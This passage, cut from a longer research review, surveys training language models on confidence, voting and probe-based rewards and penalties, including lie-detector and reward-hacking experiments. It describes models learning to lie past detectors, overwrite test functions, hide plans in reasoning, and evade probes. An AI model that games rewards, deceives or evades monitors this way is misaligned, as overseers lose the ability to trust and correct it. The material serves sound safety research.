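| 49.9%, 49.9%, 0.1%, 0.1% | 0.71 | 2.42 |

The model counts as most confident under entropy when it gives one word nearly all the probability, but under self-certainty when it gives two words almost none, even though the others are about equally likely.

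Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Without External Rewards*, used self-certainty as the only reward in a method they call Intuitor. The model writes seven answers to each maths problem. If $u_i$ is the self-certainty of answer $i$, its weight in the update is

$$A_i = \frac{u_i - \text{mean}(u)}{\text{std}(u)}$$

Training makes answers with positive weights more likely and the others less likely, without checking any of them against a known correct answer. The table compares this method on Qwen2.5-3B with ordinary reinforcement learning, which uses correct answers. Both methods trained only on maths, but LiveCodeBench tests programming.

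| Test | Before training | Intuitor, 10 steps | Intuitor, 58 steps | Correct answers, 58 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.3% | 81.1% | 79.2% | 82.6% |
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 54.4% | 61.8% | 61.2% | 63.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | 9.3% | – | 15.3% | 8.5% |

Zhao, Kang and colleagues say the maths results match those from training on correct answers, but they are two to three points lower. All of the maths gain came within the first ten steps, and then both scores slipped slightly. Some of the early improvement may have little to do with reasoning. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, largely because it learned to stop answering chat prompts with repetitive nonsense.

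Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, introduced RENT, a method that rewards low entropy instead. Because a model might gain points just by learning to put its answer where the grader looks for it, they also trained with a reward for correct formatting alone. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 76.2% to 82.3% with the entropy reward and to 77.4% with the format reward. On AIME, a harder competition, it rose from 11.0% to 27.0% with the entropy reward and to 15.6% with the format reward, though that test has only 30 questions.

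Except on GSM8K, each model was trained, without answers, on the same questions it was tested on. On GSM8K, where the training and test questions were separate, the entropy reward beat the format reward for only three of six models, and by more than about a point for only one. That is weak evidence of a general improvement in reasoning, at least on easy problems.

### A rise and then a fall

Longer training runs gave less favourable results. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems and tested it on competition problems. They compared five rewards that can be computed without knowing the correct answers. Four measure the model's confidence: self-certainty, two versions of entropy, and the probability of the whole answer. The fifth, majority voting, samples eight answers to a problem and rewards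 those that agree with the most common one.

At first, training with majority voting did as well as training on correct answers, or slightly better. Later, the reward kept rising while test accuracy fell, and the reward matched the correct answers less and less.

The confidence rewards failed in ways that follow from their formulas. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. Both entropy rewards average over tokens, so the model could raise them by adding repeated text, which is easy to predict. Models trained with self-certainty or majority voting declined more slowly and did not collapse within one pass through the problems (roughly 270 steps).

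The timing of the collapse depended on the settings and even more on the model. These figures are for majority voting:

| Run | When it collapsed |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, 64 small updates from each batch of answers | Within 20 steps |
| Llama-3.1-8B | By step 40 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, 32 answers per problem | Within 180 steps |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | By step 200 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, 16 answers per problem | Within 220 steps |
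| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, steadiest settings | Around step 1,000 |

A KL penalty delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already trained on worked solutions, still had more than 80% agreement between reward and correct answers at the end of its run. Larger models didn't last longer, and Qwen3-4B collapsed sooner than Qwen3-1.7B.

He et al. conclude that every reward of this kind eventually fails, but their evidence is too weak to support this for self-certainty. In their tuning runs, self-certainty stayed level, neither collapsing nor improving much, and their main mathematical argument doesn't cover it. The evidence of eventual failure is much stronger for entropy, probability and majority voting.

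### Why would confidence help and then hurt?

He and colleagues explain both halves of the pattern by one process, in which training amplifies whatever the model already prefers. Take majority voting, and let $p$ be the share of samples that give the most common answer. If one round of training ran until it could gain no more, the new share would be

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

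where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. Each round multiplies the odds of the leading answer by the same factor, whether that answer is right or wrong.

Suppose a model facing the problem about Bailey's savings answers 140 in 40% of samples and the correct 60 in 35%. If each round doubles the odds of the leading answer, the share answering 140 rises to 57%, 73%, 84% and then 91%, while the share answering 60 falls to 5%. If 60 had started with the small lead instead, the same process would have made the model reliably correct. The result therefore depends on how often the model's most common answer was right to begin with.

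In a test on four single problems, the leading answer's share of samples rose from 7–15% to more than 98% after 50 steps. He and colleagues also trained the model on each of 25 problems separately, with an entropy reward. The model's top answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the top answer stayed the same and only the model's certainty in it increased.

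This account explains the growing certainty well, but it is incomplete. If the model settled on its initial favourite answer to every problem, its accuracy on the training problems would match that of a majority vote by the original model. He and colleagues observed accuracy both far below and above that level. In collapsed runs, the reward agreed with the correct answers less than 1% of the time. In a run on 30 AIME problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 68.1%, while a majority vote over 1,024 answers from the original model scored 50.8%. The proof by He and colleagues assumes that the favourite never changes, but in these runs it must have changed on many problems.

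The missing part is probably that training on one problem changes the model's answers to others. He and colleagues trained the model separately on six problems where its most confident answer was usually wrong. Its answers to two problems outside that set went from wrong to right. They also trained it on 32 problems chosen because the majority answer was almost always wrong, and its scores on two competition tests still went up.

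Stability also depends on the number of training problems. Runs with up to 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. He et al. suggest that training on a small set changes the model only locally. After 600 steps, the model's output probabilities had moved about twice as far from their starting values with 512 problems as with 32.

Still, the starting point seems to predict a lot. Across seven models, those that lasted longer under majority voting also gained more from ordinary training on correct answers. The starting point may also explain a disagreement about entropy as a reward. Prabhudesai and colleagues found entropy slightly better on average than self-certainty for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When Zhao, Kang and colleagues tried entropy on Qwen2.5-1.5B, which already tended to repeat itself, the model soon produced the same character for every prompt.

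### Weighting answers or raising confidence directly

Zhao, Kang and colleagues also compared two ways of training on self-certainty. Intuitor takes a policy-gradient approach, using self-certainty to weight sampled answers. The alternative maximizes self-certainty directly, so each update makes the model's probabilities more peaked on the text it has just written. Direct maximization raised accuracy at first and then caused a collapse, while Intuitor stayed stable and reached higher accuracy.

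The likely reason is that Intuitor subtracts the group's average confidence from the confidence of each answer. If the model becomes equally more confident in all seven answers to a problem, none of them gains weight. Direct optimization doesn't compare answers this way, so the model can raise its score by becoming more confident in every answer, however many are wrong.

This is probably the most relevant confidence result for legibility, because backpropagation through a reader is also direct optimization. However, the evidence for Intuitor's stability comes from short runs. The main runs lasted between 50 and 117 steps, ending well before the point where He and colleagues saw collapses at their steadiest settings. Intuitor was also sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, which made accuracy decline after a brief climb when tripled on Qwen2.5-7B.

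Within those limits, self-certainty remained informative after training. It separated the Intuitor model's right answers from its wrong ones better than it did for a model trained on correct answers. The Intuitor model had become more confident overall, but not equally confident in all its answers.

### Rewarding a probe's score

Unlike a confidence reward, which comes entirely from the model, a probe can bring in outside knowledge, because someone has to label the examples it learns from. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (February 2026) used probes to train Gemma-3-12B-IT to make fewer false claims (hallucinations) in long factual answers. They call the method Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards. All seven researchers work at Goodfire, an interpretability company with a commercial interest in the method's success.

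The method has five stages:

1. Gemma writes answers to about 21,000 questions on subjects such as law, medicine and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro picks out nearly five million claims and checks them with web search. It finds 65% supported and 23% unsupported, and leaves the rest undecided.
2. Gemma responds to each unsupported claim by standing by it, correcting it or withdrawing it. Gemini grades the corrections and withdrawals. Only 15% of the corrections fix the error, while 69% of the withdrawals identify the right mistake.
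3. Four probes learn to imitate these labels from Gemma's activations. One finds claims and another judges whether a claim is false, with an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out examples. The other two estimate whether a correction or a withdrawal has succeeded.
4. During reinforcement learning, the probes flag doubtful claims in new answers, and Gemma writes 32 responses to each flagged claim. The relevant probe scores each response.
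5. Policy gradient makes the higher-scoring responses more likely.

The probes read a frozen copy of the original Gemma, so the trained model can raise its score only by writing something different.

The probe score was only part of the reward. The frozen Gemma also judged the text of each response. Unreadable or overlong responses received −0.2, and responses that were vague or mentioned the grading set-up received 0. The maximum reward for a withdrawal was about two-thirds of that for a correction, and a further adjustment steered training towards 60% corrections and 40% withdrawals.

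That adjustment seems to have led Gemma to fix more false claims. By step 60, Gemma was properly withdrawing about half of the false claims that the probes caught, up from 13%, but fixing only 2.6%, down from 4.2%. Withdrawing a claim was the easier way to earn the reward. By step 96, as the adjustment took effect, Gemma was fixing 10%.

### Where the 58% reduction comes from

The headline result, a 58% reduction in hallucinations, is for a whole system. The probes monitor the answer as Gemma writes it. Gemma drafts 32 responses to each flagged claim, and the chosen response is added to the answer before Gemma continues writing. The table shows unsupported claims per answer, averaged over three runs. The untrained model had the same monitoring but drafted only one response per flagged claim.

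| Unsupported claims per answer | Untrained Gemma | Trained Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| No corrections placed in the text | 17.5 | 15.8 |
| With corrections placed in the text | 13.0 | 9.6 |
| After counting what the corrections fixed or spoiled | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| Total reduction from 17.5 | 31% | 58% |

Of the 58 percentage points for the trained model, 10 come from it making fewer false claims without any help. Another 35 come from placing corrections in the text, which makes the rest of the answer more accurate. The last 13 come from the corrections resolving the claims they address.

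Monitoring alone cut the untrained model's false claims by 31%, more than half of the total reduction. Placing corrections in that model's text cut false claims by about a quarter, even though only about one in five of those corrections resolved its claim. Training on the probe scores raised the reduction to about 57% with one response per claim, roughly 26 points more than monitoring alone. Drafting 32 responses instead of one added little more.

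Gemma doesn't seem to have achieved this by saying less. Without corrections in the text, its answers contained 63.4 checkable claims on average, compared with 63.6 before training. In a blind comparison, Gemini chose the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time. Scores on standard tests barely changed, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU.

The training had one clear drawback. The untrained model defended 38% of the true claims that the probes flagged by mistake, but the trained model defended almost none, because the reward gave no credit for defending a claim. More than 85% of flagged claims were false, so abandoning them was usually right, and the model learned to do it almost every time. This spoiled about one true claim per answer, which the 58% figure already takes into account.

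Gemini supplied the labels for the probes and also graded the final results. Any systematic error in its judgments would therefore count as success in both the probe labels and the final grading. Prasad and colleagues audited samples by hand, which helps, but adding a second grader would have been better.

### Did the probes still work after training?

After 360 steps, the monitoring probes caught 61% of the trained model's false claims, compared with 62% for the original. Training never rewarded the model for evading these probes, so the reward probes are a harder test. Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on activations from both the trained model and the frozen copy, and used each set of scores to pick the best of 32 responses. The success rates were essentially the same.

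Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a post announcing the work, concludes from this that "changing behaviour turns out to be far easier than changing representations". The experiment can't show that, because with a frozen reader, changing the model's representations earned no reward. It does show that 360 steps of training didn't happen to disturb the activations that the probes read.

A harder question is whether high-scoring responses are still good once the model has trained on the score. The detailed results allow a rough check, since they show what share of the false claims caught by the probes were handled properly by Gemma, without placing corrections in the text.

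| | Fixed | Properly withdrawn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one response | 4.2% | 12.9% | 17.1% |
| Untrained, best of 32 | 11.4% | 19.3% | 30.7% |
| Trained, one response | 16.5% | 35.7% | 52.2% |
| Trained, best of 32 | 22.9% | 32.4% | 55.3% |

Selection by probe score added 14 points to the untrained model's total but only 3 to the trained model's. The smaller gain might mean that training had produced some bad responses that scored well, that the 32 responses had become more alike, or that training had already achieved most of the improvement possible with the probes. The share of fixed claims still rose by 6 points, nearly as much as before training, so the correction probe was clearly still working. Part of the shift from withdrawals to fixes comes from the selection rule, which first chooses the most common type of response and then the highest score.

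After training, Gemma handled 52% of the caught claims properly, whereas selecting from 256 of the untrained model's responses reached only 34%. Gemini judged success using web search rather than activations, so the improvement is good evidence that Gemma's responses got better and didn't merely score better on the probes.

### Why did one signal decay while the other held?

The two lines of work differ in many ways. Four of these differences could explain the outcome, but researchers have only partly tested them.

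| Difference | Confidence and voting rewards | Probe rewards | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | The model itself | Gemini with web search | Partly |
| Reader | Usually changes with the model | Frozen copy | For confidence only |
| Length of training | Some collapses within 20 steps, others near 1,000 | 360 steps | For confidence and voting only |
| Ease of the honest solution | Solving harder maths problems | Often just admitting an error | No |

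The source of the labels is the most convincing explanation. He et al. trained the same model on the same problems, changing only whether the reward came from majority voting or from correct answers. Accuracy fell under majority voting. Nobody has run the matching experiment with probes, which would train one set on Gemini's labels for Gemma's claims and another on Gemma's own labels.

But outside labels may not always be necessary. He and colleagues also had a model check its own solutions to a number puzzle, where checking is much easier than solving. The reward's accuracy fell around step 200 as the model began to exploit the check, but then recovered, and the true success rate kept rising.

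Freezing the reader can't be sufficient by itself, because the model being trained can still find text that raises the score without making its answers more accurate. Zhao, Kang and colleagues tried measuring self-certainty with a frozen copy of the original model, and training went worse than with the changing one. Near step 100, the trained model learned to add a second, already solved problem to its answers. The frozen copy gave that text a high self-certainty score, so the reward rose while accuracy collapsed. Prasad and colleagues' penalty for overlong responses and their checks on the text would probably have caught this. They didn't report a run without those checks, or one with probes on the changing model, so it is unclear how much the checks or the freezing contributed.

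The probe training ran for about a third as many steps as the longest majority-voting run. But each probe step used 32,768 responses, or nearly 12 million in total, while the majority-voting run used roughly half a million answers if it used the default settings. The probe reward therefore held up under a lot of optimization measured in responses, but only a moderate amount measured in steps. The share of claims fixed was still rising when training stopped, and Prasad and colleagues accept that further training might make evading the probe the easier option.

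For legibility, what matters most may be how easily the model can earn the reward honestly. Gemma could earn much of its reward by saying which claim was wrong, which it could already do. A small model that fails a maths problem has no similarly easy way to get it right, so it is more likely to raise its score by other means. An experiment could test this by using the same probe's score as the reward on increasingly difficult tasks and checking when the score diverges from the true success rate.

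On most of these counts, the coherence reward for ATP-Latent's decoded steps seems closer to the confidence rewards than to Goodfire's probes. When Zheng and Lee removed the reward for correct answers, nothing in training indicated which coherent chains were right, and the honest way to earn the coherence reward was to get better at maths. Accuracy rose slightly in that run, but several confidence and voting rewards also looked good early on and failed later. Finding out whether the coherence reward fails too would take a longer run with regular accuracy checks. The probe results are more encouraging, but they depend on expensive outside labels, and researchers disagree about whether developers should train on such signals at all.

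## When does penalising what a detector reads produce honesty, and when evasion?

A developer can also use a detector's score as a penalty in training, to discourage lies or cheating that ordinary graders miss. This may make the model honest, or it may cause obfuscation, in which the detector's score improves but the behaviour continues. Experiments have produced both outcomes, sometimes with the same model and data.

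### A lie detector that guides the graders

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built DolusChat, a set of about 65,000 simulated chats. Each chat contains facts given to an AI assistant, a user's question, a truthful reply and a deceptive reply. In one chat, an app's log shows that it recommended unsuitable content to underage users, and the finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. In the deceptive reply, the assistant denies that anything has. A reply counts as deceptive only if it contradicts the facts provided, so the model always has the information it needs to answer honestly.

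The set-up assumes that cheap graders prefer a lie when they don't notice it, while expensive graders recognise lies. It has three stages:

1. Expensive graders label 5% of the chats, and a linear probe learns from these labels to detect lies in a middle layer's activations.
2. The probe checks the remaining replies. An expensive grader reviews those it flags, and cheap graders handle the rest.
3. A language model trains on the graders' preferences.

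Cundy and Gleave simulated the graders by giving an undetected lie a value of 2, a truthful reply 1 and a detected lie −1. The chance that a grader prefers the lie is

$$P(\text{lie preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_{\text{lie}}}}{e^{R_{\text{lie}}} + e^{R_{\text{truth}}}}$$

where $R$ is the value of each reply. This gives 73% for an undetected lie and 12% for a detected one (the paper puts the second figure at 5%, which doesn't match its formula).

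If the detector catches a share $s$ of lies, the average lie is worth $2(1-s) - s = 2 - 3s$, which is less than a truthful reply is worth whenever $s$ is above one third. A model that lied indiscriminately would therefore do worse than an honest one against any reasonably sensitive detector. To do better than the honest model by lying, it would have to learn which lies the detector misses.

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two training methods. In the online method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reward model first learned to predict the graders' preferences. The language model then wrote eight replies to each question, and policy gradient updates made the higher-scoring ones more likely. In the offline method, DPO (direct preference optimization), the model learned from the fixed pairs of replies and wrote none of its own during training. The detector always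 read a frozen copy of the original model.

| Training | Lies the detector catches | Deceptive replies afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 22% |
| Online | 95% | 8% |
| Online | 57% | 93% |
| Offline | 82% | 15% |

Online training with the more sensitive detector made the model more honest than it had been at the start. With the less sensitive detector, the model lied almost every time, and almost none of its lies triggered the detector used in training.

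### Sensitivity, exploration and the KL penalty

Under online training, the change from honesty to evasion is abrupt as the detector's sensitivity falls. Cundy and Gleave place it at a sensitivity of about 70%, although the figures in their paper range from 60% to 75%. Below that point, more than 85% of replies were deceptive. Under offline training, lying increased gradually as sensitivity fell and stayed below 25% at realistic sensitivities. Exploration probably explains the difference. When a model generates eight replies to the same question, their scores can show which wording does well, whereas a single fixed pair shows little about what the detector misses.

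Making the detector more sensitive also produces more false alarms. This detector caught about 68% of lies when it wrongly flagged 0.1% of truthful replies, 91% when it flagged 1%, and more than 99% only when it flagged over 10%. Each false alarm leads to an expensive review, so a developer has a financial reason to choose a threshold that keeps false alarms low, but that threshold leads to evasion.

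The KL penalty mattered most with the weaker detector. At 68% sensitivity, a weak penalty led to undetected lies in about 90% of replies, and strengthening it brought lying down towards zero. At 91% sensitivity the penalty made much less difference, and under offline training it made almost none. So with an imperfect detector, some of the honesty came from keeping the model too close to its starting point to learn lies the detector would miss. Cundy and Gleave doubt that developers of the largest models could keep the penalty this strong, because recent training methods for reasoning models use increasingly weak penalties.

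A better reward model made evasion more likely. When Cundy and Gleave gave the reward model the exact value of each reply, the detector had to catch about 75% of lies before training produced an honest model, up from about 60%. A reward model that learns faster needs fewer examples to identify which lies the detector misses. Larger models might also make evasion more likely, though their lies are easier to detect, with the detector's AUROC rising from 0.981 on a model with 1 billion parameters to 0.995 on one with 70 billion. Training runs on models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend.

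Cundy and Gleave also tried a version without human review, in which any reply the detector flags counts as a lie. The results were similar up to a detector sensitivity of about 90%, but above that, lying increased again in some runs. At that sensitivity, the detector also flags many truthful replies, and these false alarms may teach the reward model what the detector responds to. This preliminary result suggests that human review does more than correct individual labels.

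Even the model that lied 93% of the time was partly detectable. Its replies scored just below the threshold used in training, but many scored well above truthful replies, so a lower threshold would have caught those while raising more false alarms.

### Penalising cheating on programming problems

In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, the graders rewarded lies. Developers more often face reward hacking, where a model earns reward through a flaw in the grading without doing the task. Wong, Engels and Nanda (*Steering RL Training*, 2025) trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a deliberate loophole that let the model replace the function that tests its code. Without a countermeasure, the model found the loophole in every run within about 100 steps, and afterwards it cheated on 79% of test problems.

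They then trained a probe on examples of this particular hack and, whenever it flagged a response, subtracted an amount equal to the full reward for a correct answer. None of the three runs learned to hack. This looks surprising because the probe was only about 80% accurate during training, and one of three runs still learned to hack against a simulated detector with 90% accuracy, made by flipping 10% of the true labels at random.

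The probe's 80% accuracy is misleading, however, because it is almost no guide to how many hacks the probe would have missed. Each run with the probe penalty produced about 51,000 responses, of which at most three were successful hacks, so nearly all of the probe's errors must have been false alarms on honest code. The simulated detector missed 10% of hacks by design. Under that detector, a hack received an average reward of $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$, more than the 0.5 for a well-formatted wrong answer, so hacking still brought more reward on problems the model couldn't solve.

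Excluding flagged responses from training worked less well than penalising them. With the probe, the model learned to hack in one of three runs, and the probe's accuracy fell during that run. Across all the runs that hacked under some detector, the detectors' accuracy dropped by about 16 points from start to finish, which may be a sign of evasion, though there were few such runs. The three successes with the penalty are also weak evidence, because a penalty that failed half the time would still produce three clean runs one time in eight.

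### Ten runs instead of three

The same researchers later repeated the work with ten runs per setting and got less encouraging results (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*). They trained a probe on related data that didn't include this hack, as a developer who hadn't yet discovered the loophole would have to do. In most runs penalised using this probe, the model still learned to hack, and the models ended up slightly worse at programming than before training.

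A probe trained on hacks from three earlier unpenalised runs did much better, preventing hacking completely when the researchers repeated those runs with the penalty. It also largely suppressed hacking in seven new runs, though these used an easier mix of problems. Together with the 2025 result, this suggests that a probe penalty works best against behaviour the developer has already seen and labelled. Wu and Tang (2026) report a possible exception in *From Rebound to Remedy*. They derived a direction for "shortcut" from pairs of ordinary sentences unrelated to programming, penalised responses that scored high on it, and suppressed a similar hack in two other small models.

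Simulated detectors that were 70% and 90% accurate, with random errors, matched or outperformed real probes and language-model judges that had been at least as accurate before training. A model can't learn to exploit random errors because every hack is equally likely to be caught. A real detector tends to miss the same kinds of response, as the lie detector did, and training can make those kinds more common. A detector's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work when used as a penalty.

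The probes in this study read the current model instead of a frozen copy, so Wong and colleagues could check whether the activations had changed as well as the text. They ran the same responses through the trained and original models and compared the probe's scores, which range from 0 to 1. The trained model's activations scored 0.24 lower on average with the first probe, and 0.32 lower in the new runs with the second. Policy gradient doesn't directly reward this change, but the penalty seems to have caused it, since the scores didn't shift when the researchers excluded flagged responses instead of penalising them. In the new runs with the second probe, the scores shifted even though the penalty was largely preventing the hack, so a developer who looked only at behaviour would have missed that the probe was becoming less reliable.

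Stronger penalties suppressed hacking better but also produced larger shifts. At the most extreme setting, 40% of runs broke down and gave almost no correct answers. Weak penalties failed because hacking still earned more reward overall, even with an occasional penalty.

Hacking was less common on easier problems, with or without a detector. Without a penalty, every run hacked on the hard set, compared with 60% on the easy set. Wu and Tang found that one of their two models never settled into hacking on easier problems, and that both hacked sooner when fewer correct answers could count towards each update. These results support the idea that a model is more likely to stay honest during training when it can earn its reward honestly.

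Wong and colleagues also rewarded the model for writing detailed and accurate biographies, and the model exploited the reward by inventing facts. The probe detected 68% of bad examples in its training data but only about 30% of the inventions that emerged during training, and a naive penalty had no effect. Goodfire's reward probes kept working on a similar task, but they were trained on labelled examples of the model's own false claims and read a frozen copy of the model.

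### The same pressure on written reasoning

Developers first saw this problem in models' written reasoning. In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when a monitor found plans to cheat in its reasoning. According to Cundy and Gleave's summary, the reasoning changed to avoid triggering the monitor.

Written reasoning can become less informative even when nobody penalises it. In *Taming CoT Obfuscation in VLMs*, Mao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B, which answers questions about images, to give safer answers. The reward depended only on the answers and rose from 0.617 to 0.852 over 200 steps. GPT-4o read the reasoning and predicted whether it met a separate standard for being safe and auditable. The monitorability score is the share of good reasoning GPT-4o recognised multiplied by the share of bad reasoning it recognised, so guessing can't average more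 than 0.25. This score rose to 0.685 by about step 80, then fell to 0.394. Mao and colleagues note that the score can't distinguish concealment from reasoning that leaves out steps.

*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* lists further routes to the same loss, including accidental leakage of the reasoning into grading.

Training pressure on a model's reasoning can also make it easier to monitor. When Mao and colleagues added a monitor's verdict to the reward, monitorability ended at 0.463 instead of 0.394. Their own method, which combined feedback on the reasoning with a penalty on sparse autoencoder features associated with stock phrases, reached 0.561. The penalty applied only when those features became more active than before training. People who read the reasoning also judged it more accurately (their score rose from 0.356 to 0.636), though they found it less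 fluent. These results are encouraging because the improvement appeared outside the penalised features, but each comes from a single training run. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) also reports gains from training for monitorability, and finds that longer reasoning doesn't explain them.

Researchers have also deliberately trained models to evade probes. *RL-Obfuscation* (Gupta and Jenner, 2025) and *Neural Chameleons* (McGuinness, Serrano and colleagues, 2025) show that this can succeed, sometimes against probes not seen in training, though some probe designs are harder to evade. This work shows that evasion is possible, but not whether ordinary training produces it.

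### What carries over to legibility scores?

Sensitivity should also matter for a legibility score, where it is the share of wrong answers that look unreadable. At the setting that best separated right from wrong answers in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's study, at least 69% of wrong answers lacked a verified trace, but so did at least 7% of right ones. Cundy and Gleave's detector caught 91% of lies with a 1% false-alarm rate. Their 70% threshold may not apply to maths problems, but a legibility score would start out as a much weaker detector than the one that produced honest models.

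The detector's errors are also unlikely to be random. Consistent wrong methods, like the one in the problem about Bailey's savings, can look readable, and training could make them more common.

A held-out reader may not be an independent check. When Wong and colleagues trained a model against one language-model judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. Two vocabulary projections or two similar decoders could easily share blind spots also.

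A KL penalty probably offers less protection when a model uses latent tokens, because it constrains the model's text but barely constrains those tokens. Offline training might be safer because it limits exploration, but the model can still learn to change its latent tokens if the loss includes a legibility score computed on the current model's latent tokens.

Honesty was also easy for the models trained on DolusChat, which only had to report facts they had been given, whereas a small model often can't solve the maths problems it gets wrong. On the other hand, the simulated graders preferred undetected lies to the truth, which gave those models a reason to lie. A reward like ATP-Latent's main one gives a model no comparable reason to produce readable mistakes, because it adds its coherence bonus only to correct answers.

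Finally, a detector that people can understand may be worse at detecting lies. Cundy and Gleave built a second lie detector from sparse autoencoder features whose descriptions mentioned deception. Its AUROC was 0.903, compared with 0.993 for the ordinary probe. A less sensitive detector is more likely to produce evasion, so a developer who chose the second detector for its transparency could end up with a less honest model.

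## Should developers train on internal signals?

Whether developers should train on an internal signal depends partly on what they would lose if it went badly. Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, thinks they would lose too much to risk it. His rule is that developers may train on a model's final output, but never on how the model produced it or on what an interpretability technique shows about that process. They need the technique to detect misbehavior, and if they train on its results, the model learns to defeat it.

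Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, traces the same argument to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2022, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." When Byrnes wrote, the best-known evidence concerned written reasoning. OpenAI (2025) found that training a model's reasoning to meet specific criteria may improve results in the short run, but leaves some misbehaviour in place and can make the model hide its intent. Applying that result to activations is a reasonable extrapolation.

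Other critics compare interpretability to a held-out test set, which researchers keep out of training so that they can test a model fairly. A developer who trains on a model's answers can still check its written reasoning, and one who trains on the reasoning can still check the activations. A developer who trains on the activations has no deeper signal to check. If a detector then stops finding bad behaviour, either the behaviour has gone or the activations have changed so that the detector misses it.

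Internals can become less readable even when developers don't train on them. Mixing Coconut's training stages on Llama made the model much less readable, although training didn't use a reader. Developers who follow Mowshowitz's rule would therefore still have to check their readers after every ordinary training run. The rule may also be too broad, since it would forbid SIM-CoT, whose training makes latent tokens more readable, at least to its own decoder. Neither point shows that training on a detector is safe, and the shift in activations under Wong and colleagues' probe penalty is a reason for caution.

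### The case for research

*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a 2026 forum post by a researcher at Google DeepMind, defends studying the technique but doesn't recommend using it on the largest models. All training optimizes some imperfect proxy for what developers want. By convention, developers may train on behaviour but not on written reasoning, and the author sees no fundamental reason to forbid training on internals. Some goals may also be easier to specify using internals, such as doing the right thing for the right reasons. Sound reasoning is one such goal, because an answer key can reward a model for answering 60 in the problem about Bailey's savings but can't show whether it subtracted 40 from 100 or guessed.

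The author also argues that training tends to find the solution that is easiest to learn. If the model has an acceptable way to earn the reward, fooling the reader only has to be harder to learn than the acceptable solution. Goodfire calls this "not fighting backprop". The argument fits Goodfire's results with Gemma better than it fits a legibility reward on hard maths, where the acceptable solution is difficult to learn.

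The author is especially worried about retraining the probe every hundred steps or so. After training against one frozen probe, a developer can probably train another that works. Repeated retraining removes each new form in which a probe could find the property, so the model may end up with no such form. One commenter doubted this, reasoning that if the activations changed once and a new linear probe could still read them, the next change would probably be similar. The author replied that the pressure builds up against "the property of being probeable". Neither cited an experiment that would settle the question.

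The author guesses that using internals to improve capabilities, such as writing cleaner code, would damage audits less than using them to make a model safe. A legibility reward doesn't fit clearly into either category, because it is meant to raise accuracy but directly changes how readable the internals are, and audits depend on that readability.

Another commenter pointed out that an ordinary reward model is a linear layer on top of a language model's final activations, so developers have been training on something like a probe for years without obvious harm to interpretability. But the reward model is normally a separate network, and the model in training can influence it only through text. This precedent therefore supports using frozen readers more than reading the activations of the model being trained.

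Critics in the comments worried mostly about what laboratories would do with the research. The author thought that changing the laboratories' training systems would not be worth the trouble unless the gain was large, but one commenter estimated that the work would take a few days. Another said that developers assume a method causes no obfuscation until someone proves otherwise. This commenter said that Anthropic once trained on written reasoning, and that OpenAI still does so through a method called deliberative alignment, without showing that it avoids obfuscation. The author answered that outsiders can easily test for obfuscation, and saw this as a reason to do more research. The author added that critics would also have to show that the tool broken by training had been useful, and did not yet trust any lie detector.

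### Can a developer limit the feedback?

Byrnes agrees with Mowshowitz about language models but describes a design that avoids the most obvious failure. His example is human compassion. A person can feel distress just from believing that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system must have access to the person's own beliefs. Byrnes argues that this doesn't corrupt the beliefs, because the brain stores beliefs and desires in different places and updates them differently, so reward changes what people want but can't directly rewrite the beliefs that the reward system uses.

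He later added the correction that if a deceptive plan happens to escape the reader, reward will make it more common. Policy gradient with a frozen reader has the same weakness. A language model is harder to protect than Byrnes's imagined system because it has no separate store of beliefs that training doesn't change. One commenter suggested restricting reward updates to the weights responsible for desires, but acknowledged that such weights may not exist.

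*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes training on internals only once, at the end, and running safety evaluations on the version from before that stage. Its analogy is a robot that scans people's brains and removes the people who are angry. Over many generations, people would evolve brains that hide anger from the scan. But if the robot did this only once and evolution then stopped, the people left really would be less angry.

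However, a final stage of training can contain thousands of updates, so it may be more like many generations than the robot's single scan. Some of He and colleagues' runs collapsed after far fewer updates. Choosing once among finished models is closer to a single scan. Evaluating the earlier version can't detect damage from the final stage, so the developer would have to test the finished model too.

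A detector can also influence training without contributing to the reward. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts by three open models on three sets of agent tasks. Its probes caught cases that a monitor reading the written reasoning had missed. The paper suggests pausing a run when a probe detects cheating, then repairing the tasks that reward cheating. The model gets no reward for evading the probe, but cheating that the probe misses still earns reward, so training can continue to favour it. Developers could use legibility similarly, by having a person inspect problems with broken traces.

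### Keeping some readers out of training

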